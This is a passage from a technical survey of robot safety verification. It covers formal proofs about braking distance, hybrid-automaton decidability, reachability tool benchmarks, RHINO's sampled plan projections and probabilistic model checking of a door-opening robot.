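To find one for the corridor robot, take the worst case. The controller decides to accelerate at speed v and doesn't get another chance to decide for the full ε seconds. In that time the robot covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. It then brakes, which takes another (v + Aε)²/2b. Adding the two distances and collecting terms gives

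S(v) = v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

With v = 1 m/s, b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the robot first covers 0.105 m and reaches 1.1 m/s. Braking takes another 0.3025 m, so the robot needs 0.4075 m of free space.

The invariant is that the free distance is at least the braking distance. Call the difference the robot's margin, m = d − v²/2b. While the robot brakes, d falls at the rate v and the braking distance falls at the same rate, so m′ = −v + v = 0 and the margin doesn't change. While it accelerates, m′ = −(1 + A/b)v. Over one cycle the margin therefore shrinks by at most (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv), which is the second term of S(v). So the guard d ≥ S(v) lets the robot accelerate only when its margin is large enough to last the cycle. The margin never falls below zero, and since v²/2b can't be negative, neither can d. (In the worst case the robot comes to rest just touching the box.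 Replacing ≥ with > in the guard and the starting condition removes even that.)

*Differential dynamic logic*, Platzer's logic, turns this argument into something a computer can check. It describes the robot as a small program:

((a := −b ∪ (?d ≥ S(v); a := A)); t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})*

The symbol ∪ offers a choice, and ? marks a test that must succeed before the program can go on. The part in braces lets the variables follow their differential equations for any length of time, provided the condition after & holds, and the star repeats everything any number of times. If α stands for the program, [α] d ≥ 0 means that d ≥ 0 after every possible run of it. The theorem to prove is

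m ≥ 0 ∧ v ≥ 0 → [α] d ≥ 0, for any positive A, b and ε.

The proof has three parts: the invariant holds at the start, it implies d ≥ 0, and one pass through the loop preserves it. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Mitsch, Jin and colleagues, 2026), from a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, contains a machine-checked proof with the same three parts. It uses a similar accelerate-or-brake model but shows only that the speed never becomes negative. The theorem prover, KeYmaera X, reduces the claim to statements about real numbers and passes these to an arithmetic solver, so the proof relies on the solver being correct.

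The theorem covers every speed, every starting distance that leaves enough room to brake, every positive A, b and ε, and any number of decisions at irregular intervals. No set of test runs can cover all these cases, so testing can miss a mistake. Suppose the programmer had let the robot accelerate whenever the free distance was at least the braking distance plus the distance covered in one cycle at the current speed. This rule is plausible but wrong. At 1 m/s it requires 0.35 m, which is 5.75 cm too little. A test at that speed would reveal the mistake only if the robot decided to accelerate with between 35 and 40.75 cm free and the next decision came more than about 65 milliseconds later. In the worst case, the robot hits the box at nearly half a metre per second.

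### What an algorithm can decide

Ideally, a computer could determine whether any given hybrid automaton is safe. Doyen and colleagues describe the classes of automata for which this is possible. A safety question is *decidable* for a class of automata if some algorithm stops with the right answer for every automaton in the class.

| Class | Allowed rates of change | Decidable? | What a modeller cannot express |
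|---|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | Every variable is a clock with rate 1 | Yes | Speeds, or clocks that pause |
| Initialised rectangular automata | Any rate within a fixed interval; a variable gets a fresh value whenever its interval changes | Yes | A robot that slows down wherever it happens to be and continues from there |
| Stopwatch automata | 1 or 0 | No | More than one driving speed |
| Rectangular automata | Any rate within a fixed interval | No | A rate that depends on another variable, as in d′ = −v |

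A timed automaton can model a robot taking four to six seconds to cross a stretch of corridor, which is enough to answer many questions about deadlines, but it can't represent that the robot is halfway across when someone steps out of a door.

An initialised rectangular automaton can model a robot that drives at between 0.8 and 1 m/s. If the robot then slows to a crawl, the rate of its position changes, so the model must reset the position to a value that doesn't depend on the old one. This works if the robot always slows down at the same marker on the floor, because the reset can put it at the marker. But a robot that slows down for a box may be anywhere, and the model would have to discard its position when it matters most.

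Dropping that requirement for just one variable makes the problem undecidable, even if that variable has only two possible rates and all the others are clocks. The rates can be 0 and 1, so a robot that either stands still or drives at exactly 1 m/s belongs to a class for which no algorithm can decide every case. Limiting the question to a fixed period of time restores decidability for rectangular automata if no variable's rate ever changes sign, as with the position of a robot that never reverses, but not in general. Some other cases become decidable if the question allows for small disturbances.

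Undecidability limits fully automatic methods, but people can still prove a particular automaton safe. The braking robot falls outside every class in the table because its distance changes at a rate that depends on its speed, yet its safety proof fits in a paragraph.

### Robots that turn and people who walk

Stefan Mitsch, Platzer and colleagues applied this kind of proof to much more realistic robots in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016). Their robots move in two dimensions and can change speed and rate of turning. They give several versions of the proof, each with different assumptions about the surroundings and the hardware. The straight corridor is enough to show how much extra distance each assumption requires.

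**Obstacles that stand still.** The robot needs the 0.4075 m worked out above.

For moving obstacles, the proof assumes a top speed V. No robot can guarantee that nobody will walk into it, so the requirement becomes *passive safety*, meaning that the robot never collides while it is moving. The required clearance must now also include the distance the obstacle can travel before the robot stops, which is V(ε + (v + Aε)/b). For a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, this adds 0.91 m, for a total of about 1.32 m.

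**Obstacles that need room to stop.** A passively safe robot can still cause an accident by stopping suddenly in front of someone who has no time to react. *Passive friendly safety* requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, so the proof also needs assumptions about how quickly they react and how hard they can brake.

**Sensors with a limited range.** Another version, *passive orientation safety*, deals with robots that can sense only part of their surroundings.

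When sensors and actuators are inaccurate, the proof assumes limits on their errors. If the corridor robot's distance reading may be up to 5 cm too long and its brakes up to 20% weaker than rated, the required distance from a stationary box rises from 0.4075 m to about 0.53 m.

This result is stronger than that of methods that only make collisions unlikely. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* claims that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model". To meet that condition, someone has to make sure that the real robot and corridor stay within the model's values for parameters such as V, b, ε and the sensor error, since a wet floor changes b and a running child changes V.

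### What current tools can handle

Reachability tools deal best with linear systems that have no jumps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well tools scale in the competition's linear category, which models heat spreading through a block with one variable for each point of a mesh. The tool CORA needed 22 seconds for 8,000 variables and 1,193 seconds for 125,000. Neither CORA nor its competitor JuliaReach managed a million variables, for which the full matrix would take up eight terabytes. Since developers often tune their tools to known problems, the organisers also generated random systems that nobody had seen before. CORA verified one with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds without manual help, while JuliaReach verified none with more than 100.

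The problems with jumps are much smaller. The largest was a car's powertrain with 51 variables, which took CORA 227 seconds and JuliaReach 0.009 seconds. Another was a platoon of three vehicles whose radio link may fail at any moment. CORA took 8 or 25 seconds, depending on how tight the limit was, to prove that the vehicles keep a minimum distance over 20 seconds of driving.

The motion of a robot that steers is nonlinear because its direction of travel depends on the sine and cosine of an angle. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested six tools on nonlinear problems, including a car that follows a planned path through traffic despite measurement errors and disturbances. The model has ten variables, which are the steering angle, heading, speed and two position coordinates for both the car and the path it should follow. Three tools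 proved that the car stays on the road and hits nothing, in 32, 152 and 573 seconds. The fastest, JuliaReach, can't represent disturbances that vary over time, so it treated them as unknown constants, which makes the problem easier and its proof weaker. The other three tools produced no result, one of them because of a bug in a new version.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the number of vehicles or robots rather than the number of variables. Its tool explores only the combinations of modes that the robots can reach. It verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds on a laptop.

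### Who finds the invariant?

The most common complaint about the logical approach is that someone has to come up with the invariant. For the braking robot, it follows from school physics, but it is harder to find for a robot arm or a drone in the wind.

The competition gives some idea of how much a computer can do alone. Mitsch and colleagues report that KeYmaera X proved 50 of 61 small examples fully automatically, taking 2.2 seconds at most. With hand-written proof scripts, it proved 60. In a set of 141 purely continuous problems, most of them harder, it proved 85 automatically, up from 59 the year before, and 101 with scripts. HHLPy, a prover that relies on users to supply the invariants, proved 103. It failed mostly where its developers hadn't found a suitable invariant. The best guide to real work is the set of eight larger case studies, which cover trains, aircraft and two robots that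 avoid collisions. KeYmaera X proved five of them automatically and all eight with scripts.

The objection therefore holds for difficult systems, although it is losing force. Defenders also point out that the effort can produce more general results. Geretti and colleagues tested the tools on a chemical reaction in which the three concentrations always add up to the same total, requiring tight bounds on that total after 40 seconds. The numerical tools took between 25 and 6,432 seconds for each of three settings of the reaction rates. KeYmaera X proved in 0.2 seconds that the total never changes, for all possible rates. However, a conserved quantity is the ideal case for an invariant. On a pair of coupled oscillators, KeYmaera X could handle only a simplified version lasting a tenth of a second, and needed 54 million proof steps, while JuliaReach verified the full seven seconds in 0.4 seconds.

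### Loose sets and false alarms

Reachability tools don't need an invariant, but they can raise false alarms. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026), eight outdoor drones compute their own reachable sets in flight as a run-time monitor. Each drone calculates a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds, broadcasts it, and checks whether it overlaps with the others' boxes. In one comparison, the sets for two drones overlapped after a millisecond of computation, which meant a collision was possible. With 50 milliseconds, which allowed smaller time steps, the sets no longer overlapped. The whole check takes about half a second, mostly for radio transmission.

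More computation isn't always enough. For the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the initial states into 13 smaller sets and add two artificial guards by hand to keep the computed set from growing uncontrollably. Some tools are also much more sensitive than others to the size of the initial set. On a model of enzyme activity with seven variables, Geretti and colleagues made the initial range of each variable ten times as wide. DynIbex's running time rose from 12 seconds to 1,820, and its final bound on one variable grew from 0.01 to 2.07, even though it had split the initial states into 64 parts. JuliaReach took about a second both times, and its bound grew only from 0.003 to 0.031.

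Looseness can also be a deliberate choice. Verse is about ten times as fast as JuliaReach on scenarios with many agents, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that its reachable sets are looser. For a controller with plenty of margin, the extra speed is worth the lost precision.

### Too few dimensions?

Ten variables are enough for a car, but a robot controller's own calculations can add many more. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, studied controllers that choose each command by gradient descent, repeatedly improving a short plan before carrying out its first part. To verify such a controller, they had to treat the unfinished plan as part of the state. A drone that moves in a vertical plane has six physical variables, and its plan adds eight, for two propellers over four time steps. A cart that balances a pole has only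 four physical variables, but the formula for improving its first planned command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. Le and colleagues verified that both systems settle close to their target from a range of starting states, over periods of up to five seconds.

Defenders reply that a safety proof needs only the variables on which safety depends. The proof for the corridor robot uses distance, speed and a clock. How the robot decides where to go doesn't matter, because the guard d ≥ S(v) applies whatever the reason for accelerating. This works well for braking in front of a box, but less well when safety depends on the plan itself, as it did for RHINO, which switched off the sonars that would have detected the table.

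A related complaint is that many of the tools can't describe how robots make decisions. Borquez, Peng and Bansal (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems*, note that the early tools mostly required simple motion and didn't allow continuous control inputs, and that many later ones allow only mode switches that the system is forced to make. A legged robot, however, chooses when to change its gait. Their method works backwards from failure to find the states from which a crash is unavoidable, then computes a controller that avoids those states and chooses when to switch modes. They tested it on a real four-legged robot.

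Engineers rarely use these tools. Li and colleagues think this is mainly because someone has to translate the robot's design by hand into a special modelling language, and it is seldom clear in advance that the proof will be worth the work. In Verse, engineers describe the robots, the map and the sensors in Python, and a compiler produces the hybrid automaton. Li and colleagues proved that the automaton's executions correspond exactly to the runs of the scenario, which removes one source of error. The engineer still has to supply the equations of motion and the limits on sensor noise.

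## The case for predicting likely flaws from sampled executions

The proofs in the previous section reduce a robot's decisions to a few modes and leave out most of its software. Beetz and Grosskreutz instead started with the program that already ran on RHINO, the office courier. They argued that a model detailed enough to predict what such a program will do is too large to search, but that a delivery robot does not need to search it. While it works, the robot only has to detect when its current plan will probably go wrong and change the plan in time, and a few random simulations are enough to detect this.

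They also argued against preparing for every conceivable problem. A car won't start with a banana in its tailpipe, but a driver who checks the tailpipe before every trip does worse on average than one who never checks. If the model includes that possibility, a strong plan has to include the check. RHINO's plans omit such checks by design, and the robot deals with problems when it meets or foresees them.

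### Plans that react

RHINO's plans are programs in Reactive Plan Language (RPL). Both the language and the idea of simulating its plans come from McDermott's work at Yale. *Transformational Planning of Reactive Behavior* (McDermott, 1992) tried them on an imaginary robot that carried balls and boxes around a grid. An RPL plan can contain loops, variables, processes that run at the same time, and instructions such as "whenever you pass a door, estimate how far it is open" and "wait until A-113 is open, then deliver the mail there". A process must obtain a lock on the wheels before it can move the robot. A more urgent process can take the lock away, and the interrupted one later plans a new route from the robot's current position.

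Beetz and Grosskreutz call these programs *concurrent reactive plans*. In one of their examples, RHINO has to go to A-111 and then reach A-120 by 10:30. Meanwhile, one process measures the doors along the hallway and another waits for A-113 to open. Whether the robot makes a detour to A-113 depends on whether the door is open and whether the robot passes close enough to measure it with its laser. To predict what the robot will do, you therefore have to predict where it will be and what it will sense there. A planner that treats each delivery as a single step can't foresee the detour or the missed deadline it may cause.

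The plans that RHINO projected were typically several hundred lines long. At any moment, a few of a plan's processes are active and many more are waiting for conditions that may come true at a bad time. Calculating the probability of every possible course of events would take far too much computation. A random simulation follows only one course of events, so the computation it needs doesn't depend on how many others are possible.

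### A hybrid automaton with chance

The model behind these simulations is a *probabilistic hybrid action model*, or PHAM. It is a hybrid automaton in which each mode corresponds to a set of active control processes and their settings. Within a mode, the robot moves in a straight line at constant velocity. If it is at x₀ at time t₀, its position at time t is

x(t) = x₀ + (t − t₀)v.

Real paths curve, but a chain of straight segments was close enough for RHINO.

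Suppose RHINO is leaving room A-117, about 2.2 metres from its first waypoint. It drives slowly, in the "office" setting, while a second process monitors the distance to the doorway. If the robot comes within a metre of the doorway, it jumps to a mode with the "doorway" setting and continues towards the same waypoint. If it reaches the waypoint first, it jumps to a mode that keeps the "office" setting and heads for the next waypoint. Every instruction in the plan that waits for something adds a jump condition like these, so the modes and jumps follow directly from the text of the program.

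A jump can have several successors, each with its own probability. In one example, the robot enters one version of the doorway mode with probability 12/16 and another with probability 4/16. The two versions have different velocities to represent inaccurate steering.

The model also includes events that the robot doesn't cause. Some occur at random, with a set average time between them. If someone opens a closed door every 30 minutes on average, the chance that it opens in the next two minutes is 1 − e^(−2/30), or about 6.4%. Events that people roughly expect, such as an office's occupant returning from lunch at around 12:25, have their own rules.

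Sensors can be wrong too. When the plan uses the camera to look for a letter, the model determines which objects are at that spot in the simulated world. For each object, it then randomly draws whether the camera detects it and what properties it appears to have. The simulated plan receives this reading instead of the true state, so it may act on an error just as the real one would.

### Running the plan without moving the robot

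A *projection* is one simulated run of the plan through this model. McDermott built his projector from the same interpreter that executes plans on the robot, as did Beetz and Grosskreutz. The interpreter runs the real program, including its loops and interrupts. The projector replaces only the motor commands and sensor readings, drawing an outcome for each from the model and recording it on a timeline.

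At each step, the projector compares the times of the next event the plan will produce, the next sensor reading the plan is waiting for, and the next outside event. It adds the earliest to the timeline, updates the simulated world, lets the plan react, and repeats until the plan finishes.

As with tools that check program code directly, nobody has to write a separate description of the plan, only the rules for the motors, the sensors and the building.

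Because the paths are straight, the projector can calculate when the robot will cross the edge of a region and skip ahead to that moment, which is faster than advancing the simulation in tiny steps. Room A-120, for example, is the region with x-coordinates between 860 and 1265 and y-coordinates below 817. The projector has to redo the calculation if a new process starts waiting for something. When the robot enters the hallway, for instance, the process that measures doors becomes active, and the projector has to add the moments at which the robot will pass each door.

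### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

Beetz and Grosskreutz proved that projections follow the hybrid automaton with high probability. For any small probability ε, there are timing settings such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the simulated motion between two consecutive outside events is a trajectory the automaton allows. Successor modes also occur with the probabilities the modeller specified.

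The guarantee can't be certain because, in the model's rule language, nothing can happen at the instant a condition becomes true. A jump comes after a random delay, which the modeller can make short on average but can't remove.

If every jump should come within δ seconds of its condition becoming true, half of that time allows for the wait until the model's clock next ticks, when the simulation detects the condition. The other half allows for the random delay. If the delay averages a seconds, it exceeds δ/2 with probability e^(−δ/(2a)), and setting a = δ/(2 ln(1/ε)) makes this probability exactly ε. For a jump to come within a tenth of a second 99% of the time, the clock must tick at least every 50 milliseconds and the delay must average no more than about 11 milliseconds.

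Mistakes occur when two conditions become true in quick succession and the jump for the later one happens to come first. In A-117, the robot might reach its waypoint a moment before it comes within a metre of the doorway, and the simulation might process these events in the wrong order. Shorter delays can make such mistakes arbitrarily rare, but never impossible.

The theorem compares projections only with the automaton, which may itself describe the robot poorly. It also applies only to the version of the model with a ticking clock, which Beetz and Grosskreutz considered impractical for all but the simplest cases. They offer no such theorem for the version that ran on RHINO, which calculates crossing times instead.

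### Two yellow envelopes

A small example illustrates the method best. RHINO has to take a letter in a yellow envelope from A-111 to A-117. It also has to take a letter from A-113 to A-120, but it doesn't know the colour of that envelope. The second errand is on hold because A-113 was closed when the robot tried it earlier. Now, outside A-117, RHINO receives evidence that A-113 has opened.

The robot's beliefs now include a probability that A-113 is open and probabilities for the colours of the letters on the desk inside. Because its beliefs have changed, the robot re-examines its plan. Each projection begins by drawing a possible state of the world from these beliefs.

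- If A-113 is still closed, the simulated robot drives past, fetches the yellow letter and delivers it.
- If A-113 is open, the plan reschedules itself. The robot picks up the letter in A-113 and then the one in A-111, and delivers them to A-120 and A-117. If the first envelope isn't yellow, all goes well.
- If A-113 is open and the first envelope is yellow, the robot arrives in A-111 with one yellow letter already on board. It mustn't carry two that it could mix up, so the second pickup fails.

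The flaw occurs because the part of the program that reorders the stops doesn't work out what the robot will be carrying later. Beetz and Bennewitz, in *Planning, Scheduling, and Plan Execution for Autonomous Robot Office Couriers*, describe a scheduler for the same robot that keeps two red letters apart by finishing one delivery before it starts the other. But that works only if the scheduler knows both colours beforehand. With the projections, the robot can also handle a colour it can only guess.

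Suppose the robot believes that A-113 is open with probability 0.9 and that the letter is yellow with probability 0.8. If the two are independent, the pickup fails with probability 0.72, and three or four out of five projections typically show the failure. A repair rule then adds a constraint to the plan so that the robot delivers the letter from A-113 before it enters A-111, which makes the route a little longer. The robot could also leave the letter in A-113 for later, or send an email asking for an envelope that isn't yellow.

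Beetz and Grosskreutz ran both versions of the plan with RHINO's control software, in the situation where the letter is yellow. Without the projections, the robot failed to load the second letter, but it avoided the problem when the constraint was added.

### Two projections out of five

A robot that relies on a few random projections needs a rule for when to take a flaw seriously. RHINO reported a flaw if it appeared in at least k of n projections. Suppose the flaw has probability p in each projection. Projections are independent, so the chance that exactly j of them contain the flaw is C(n, j) pʲ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j projections out of n. The detector misses the flaw if it appears fewer than k times, so for k = 2 the chance of a report is

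1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

With five projections and a flaw that occurs half the time, this comes to 1 − 1/32 − 5/32, or about 81.2%. Beetz and Grosskreutz tested three versions of the detector, with three, four and five projections. The 50% and 80% columns below repeat their figures, and the others are calculated from the same formula.

| Flaw reported if it appears in at least | Flaw probability 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
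|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 projections | 0.03% | 0.7% | 10.4% | 50.0% | 89.6% |
| 2 of 4 projections | 0.06% | 1.4% | 18.1% | 68.8% | 97.3% |
| 2 of 5 projections | 0.10% | 2.3% | 26.3% | 81.2% | 99.3% |

As its designers intended, the detector with five projections nearly always catches a flaw that would ruin four runs in five. It reports a flaw with a probability below τ = 5% less than 2.3% of the time, so the robot seldom slows its plan to avoid an unlikely flaw. The detector requires a flaw to appear in at least two projections because, if one were enough, it would report a flaw with a 5% probability 23% of the time.

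When a flaw's probability lies between the thresholds, the verdict depends largely on chance. If RHINO assigned equal probabilities to A-113 being open or shut, and to the letter being yellow or not, the pickup would fail with probability 0.25. Five projections would lead to a report of this flaw 37% of the time. Such inconsistency is acceptable only if flaws in this range matter as little as Beetz and Grosskreutz assumed.

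If a flaw has a probability of 1%, the detector misses it about 99.9% of the time. The detector is meant to ignore such flaws, so this is not a defect, but the absence of a report is almost no evidence that there are none.

More projections allow finer distinctions. Beetz and Grosskreutz list how many it takes to tell a flaw above θ from one below τ with 95% accuracy:

| Report flaws above (θ) | Ignore flaws below (τ) | Projections |
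|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 9 |
| 20% | 5% | 78 |
| 10% | 5% | 392 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,331 |

Beetz and Grosskreutz report that one projection took up to a second, and elsewhere say a couple of seconds. Even at one second each, 1,331 projections take 22 minutes. The courier planned about 15 to 25 minutes ahead, so most of the tour would be over before the projections finished. Much of the computing time went into recording every detail of the program's state. Beetz and Grosskreutz expected simpler models to make projections up to ten times as fast, and thought that a rate of about 100 per second would make the method practical for a number of realistic problems. At that rate, the 1,331 projections would take 13 seconds.

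These sample sizes are consistent with a normal approximation to the binomial formula, which is rough at both ends of the list. Reporting a flaw if it appears at least three times in about 630 projections separates 1% from 0.1% with 95% accuracy, so about half the listed number of projections is enough. The list gives three projections for telling an 80% flaw from a 5% one, which is too few. Requiring two sightings in three catches the 80% flaw only 89.6% of the time, and requiring one raises a false alarm about the 5% flaw 14% of the time. Four projections are enough. Neither correction changes the overall conclusion much.

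### From the simulator to the museum

Beetz and Grosskreutz checked the projector's predictions against a robot simulator. They projected the delivery tour with the 10:30 deadline, which produced a timeline of about 300 events and required the projector to recalculate its list of upcoming events 21 times. They then ran the plan 50 times in the simulator. The paths varied, but the projector had correctly predicted that the robot would take the opportunity to visit A-113, and they describe the predictions that matter for repairing plans as perfect. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one plan in one corridor. Because the comparison was between two simulations, it also can't reveal errors that both share.

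In the longest trial with a real robot, Minerva guided visitors at the Smithsonian for 13 days. *Integrated, Plan-Based Control of Autonomous Robots in Human Environments* (Beetz, Arbuckle and colleagues, 2001) reports that Minerva was in service for more than 94 hours, gave 620 tours and travelled over 44 kilometres. Its controller differed from RHINO's only in its top-level plans and some of the routines that adapt them. The controller changed its own plan about 3,200 times while running, and according to Beetz and Grosskreutz, its concurrent processes never deadlocked.

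That is strong evidence that a robot can safely rewrite a reactive plan while executing it, but much weaker evidence for predicting flaws. The 3,200 changes added new commands, deleted finished ones and scheduled tours, and Beetz and colleagues don't report how many, if any, followed from a predicted flaw.

A separate experiment tested prediction more directly. In situations that required foresight, RHINO with prediction did better than controllers without it, and it still performed well in other situations. Beetz and colleagues give no figures for this comparison, so it isn't clear how large the benefit was or how often a robot in an office needs foresight.

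The method also needs a lot of preparation. Programmers wrote the rules for projecting RHINO's navigation by hand, for particular plans and possibly for that one building. Beetz and Grosskreutz hoped that robots would eventually learn such rules from records of their own runs. They expected planning to be much more useful for recognising and handling objects, but restricted themselves to navigation because the robots of the time weren't good enough at those tasks.

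Four years later, *Using Physics- and Sensor-based Simulation for High-Fidelity Temporal Projection* (Mösenlechner and Beetz, 2009) replaced the handwritten rules about the effects of actions with a physics engine. In one projection of a robot laying a table, a plate slips out of the gripper and lands upside down, and the robot can no longer pick it up. A model in which "pick up the plate" either succeeds or fails would not contain this situation. The simulator also covers cases that would be tedious to write rules for, such as a robot that should carry fewer plates after washing its grippers because wet grippers have less friction.

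Greater realism didn't restore the guarantee. Mösenlechner and Beetz acknowledge that simulations can sample possible episodes but can't be used to prove claims about all of them.

### Software or its physical effects?

Beetz and Grosskreutz took the vocabulary of hybrid automata from Alur, Henzinger and their colleagues, but they made a questionable distinction between that work and their own. They wrote that verification with hybrid automata aims to prove critical aspects of the software "rather than the physical effects of running this software".

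One of the papers they cite for this, *Automatic symbolic verification of embedded systems* (Alur, Henzinger and Ho, 1996), uses real-valued variables to represent quantities in the environment, such as pressure and temperature. If a program switches on a heater, a model of this kind includes the rise in temperature, which is a physical effect of running the program. *HyTech*, by Henzinger, Ho and Wong-Toi, likewise models continuous change, using differential equations. The proofs about braking robots in the previous section, most of which came later, are almost entirely about physical effects.

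The remark is wrong about what the models contain, but it has some truth, because much of this research was meant to get control software right. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998), in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, give embedded control programs as their example of a hybrid system.

If anything, the physics in a PHAM is the simpler of the two. Constant velocity is about the simplest motion a hybrid automaton can have, and the tool that Alur and colleagues described in 1996 could already handle it. A robot in a PHAM slows down only by jumping from one speed to another, so the model can't be used to calculate a stopping distance.

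A basic hybrid automaton can include an outside event, such as someone opening a door, as a jump that may occur at any moment, but it can't represent how likely the jump is. Beetz and Grosskreutz were therefore only half right when they also wrote that the basic framework of hybrid systems ignores outside events. A PHAM adds probabilities, sensors that can be wrong, and the execution of a full program whose processes interrupt each other. The yellow envelope example requires all of these except the faulty sensors, and it requires hardly any physics.

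### When flaws are not disasters

The approach depends on the benign environment that Beetz and Grosskreutz assumed. They need this assumption partly because they want robots to learn from experience, which involves making mistakes, and partly because a planner that judges plans by a few randomly sampled projections will occasionally replace a good plan with a worse one. Such replacements are tolerable only if bad plans do little harm.

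For mail, the assumption is reasonable, because a failed pickup means another trip and a missed deadline annoys someone. It is harder to justify for the robot's movement, since the robot drives among people and furniture. RHINO and Minerva had a separate collision-avoidance module that used actual sensor readings to steer around obstacles, and the PHAM mostly leaves this module out. So the environment was benign partly because other software prevented accidents, which let the projector concentrate on mail delivery.

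This division of labour has gaps. RHINO's plans could undermine the collision avoidance by switching off the sonars while the robot is in a doorway with a table in it. Beetz and Grosskreutz covered that case with a rule. If the robot's path leads into an object that it can't get around, the projector checks whether the sensors that could detect the object are on, and predicts a bump if they aren't. But the rule applies only to objects that the robot has been told about, and the detector reports a bump only if it is fairly likely.

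Many robots don't operate in benign environments. *A survey on probabilistic planning and temporal scheduling with safety guarantees*, by Vermaelen, Dinh and Holvoet, starts from the premise that autonomous robots are often safety-critical and that their unsafe behaviour can be disastrous. For such robots, a threshold of 50% is too high, regardless of how the flaw would affect their average performance.

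An obvious remedy is to account for the severity of a flaw, which RHINO's detector doesn't do. Beetz and Grosskreutz mention this as an extension, and McDermott had already built a version of it. His planner estimated how much fixing each bug would improve the plan. He took the value of a plan to be its average value over the projections and set risk aversion aside.

Averaging over a few projections works badly for rare accidents. Suppose a plan has a 1% chance of an accident that is 1,000 times as bad as a mixed-up letter. The expected harm is ten mixed-up letters, which is more than enough reason to change the plan. But in 95% of cases, none of the robot's five projections will contain the accident, and the estimated harm will be zero. In nearly all the other cases, one projection will contain it, and the estimate will be 200 mixed-up letters. These estimates are right on average, but the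 robot makes only one of them before it drives off.

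## The case for calculating or estimating probabilities in a formal model

An exhaustive search would find a rare accident that RHINO's five projections miss, but it wouldn't show how likely the accident is. Marta Kwiatkowska, Gethin Norman, David Parker, Håkan Younes, Axel Legay and others take a position between the two. They keep a formal model and a requirement written in logic, but calculate or estimate the probability that the requirement holds.

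The earliest algorithms for this date from the 1980s, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the field's applications. Computer scientists wanted to check programs that make random choices, such as which of several identical processes should go first. Robots became a major application later, because their sensors and motors are unreliable and people get in their way.

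### A door that may jam

In the finite-state models described earlier, a door whose lock might jam for good left the robot with only a weak plan, one that may succeed. Suppose that each push opens the door with probability 0.7, jams it for good with probability 0.05, and otherwise leaves it as it was, so that the robot can try again. The door opens within two tries with probability

0.7 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.875.

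Let x be the probability that the door eventually opens if the robot may push any number of times. After a push that changes nothing, the robot is back where it started, so x = 0.7 + 0.25x, which gives x = 0.7/0.75, or about 0.933. No plan is guaranteed to succeed, but this one usually does. A door that opened on 10% of pushes and jammed on 65% would also allow only a weak plan, but the robot would get through about 13% of the time.

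This model is a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each possible step from one state to the next. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so a tenth push has the same odds as the first if both start from the same state.

A *Markov decision process* adds choices. Each state has one or more available actions, each with its own probabilities for the next state. A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule for choosing actions. Once the strategy is fixed, only chance is left and the model behaves as a Markov chain. Suppose the robot can also phone the receptionist, who comes and opens the door nine times in ten, even after a failed push. If she doesn't come, the robot gives up.

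| Strategy | Door opens within two actions | Door opens eventually |
|---|---|---|
| Push until the door opens or jams | 0.875 | 0.933 |
| Phone at once | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Push once, then phone if necessary | 0.925 | 0.925 |

A robot with little time should push once and then phone, while one with plenty of time should keep pushing. A model without probabilities can't distinguish these strategies, because each may fail.

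### Putting a probability into a formula

*Probabilistic computation tree logic* (PCTL) replaces the "in every execution" and "in at least one" of ordinary computation tree logic with an operator P that compares a probability with a bound. For the door:

- P≥0.9 [**F** open]: the door eventually opens with probability at least 0.9.
- P≥0.9 [**F**≤2 open]: it opens within two actions with probability at least 0.9.

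If the robot only pushes, the first formula is true and the second is false. When several strategies are available, *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes two ways to use a formula, verification and strategy synthesis. Verification checks whether the formula holds under every strategy. The first formula passes because even the worst strategy, phoning at once, gives a probability of 0.9. Synthesis looks for one strategy that satisfies the formula. If the bound rises to 0.93, verification fails, but synthesis returns the strategy of pushing until the door opens or jams.

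An engineer can also omit the bound and ask for the best or worst value. For a robot crossing a small grid, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the query Pmax=? [¬hazard **U** goal] to find the highest probability of reaching the goal without first entering the hazardous square. A similar operator, R, is used to calculate averages, such as the expected number of steps to the goal.

### Calculating the exact value

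The door needed one equation with one unknown. A larger Markov chain has an unknown for each state, namely the probability of reaching the goal from there:

x(s) = Σ P(s, s′) x(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. Goal states have the value 1, and states from which the goal is out of reach have the value 0. In a decision process, x(s) is the largest such sum over the available actions, or the smallest if the question is about the worst strategy.

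Solving these equations exactly takes a lot of computation. *Policy iteration* fixes a strategy, solves its equations, improves the strategy and repeats. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) found an exact version practical only for small problems, because the time needed to solve the equations by elimination grows with the cube of the number of states, so doubling the states multiplies it by eight.

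Most tools therefore use *value iteration*, which starts with a guess for every state and repeatedly replaces each value with the one its equation gives. For the pushing robot, starting from 0 gives the probability of success within one push, then within two, and so on. If the values start at 1 instead, they approach the same answer from above.

| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
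| 1 | 0.7000 | 0.9500 |
| 2 | 0.8750 | 0.9375 |
| 3 | 0.9188 | 0.9344 |
| 4 | 0.9297 | 0.9336 |

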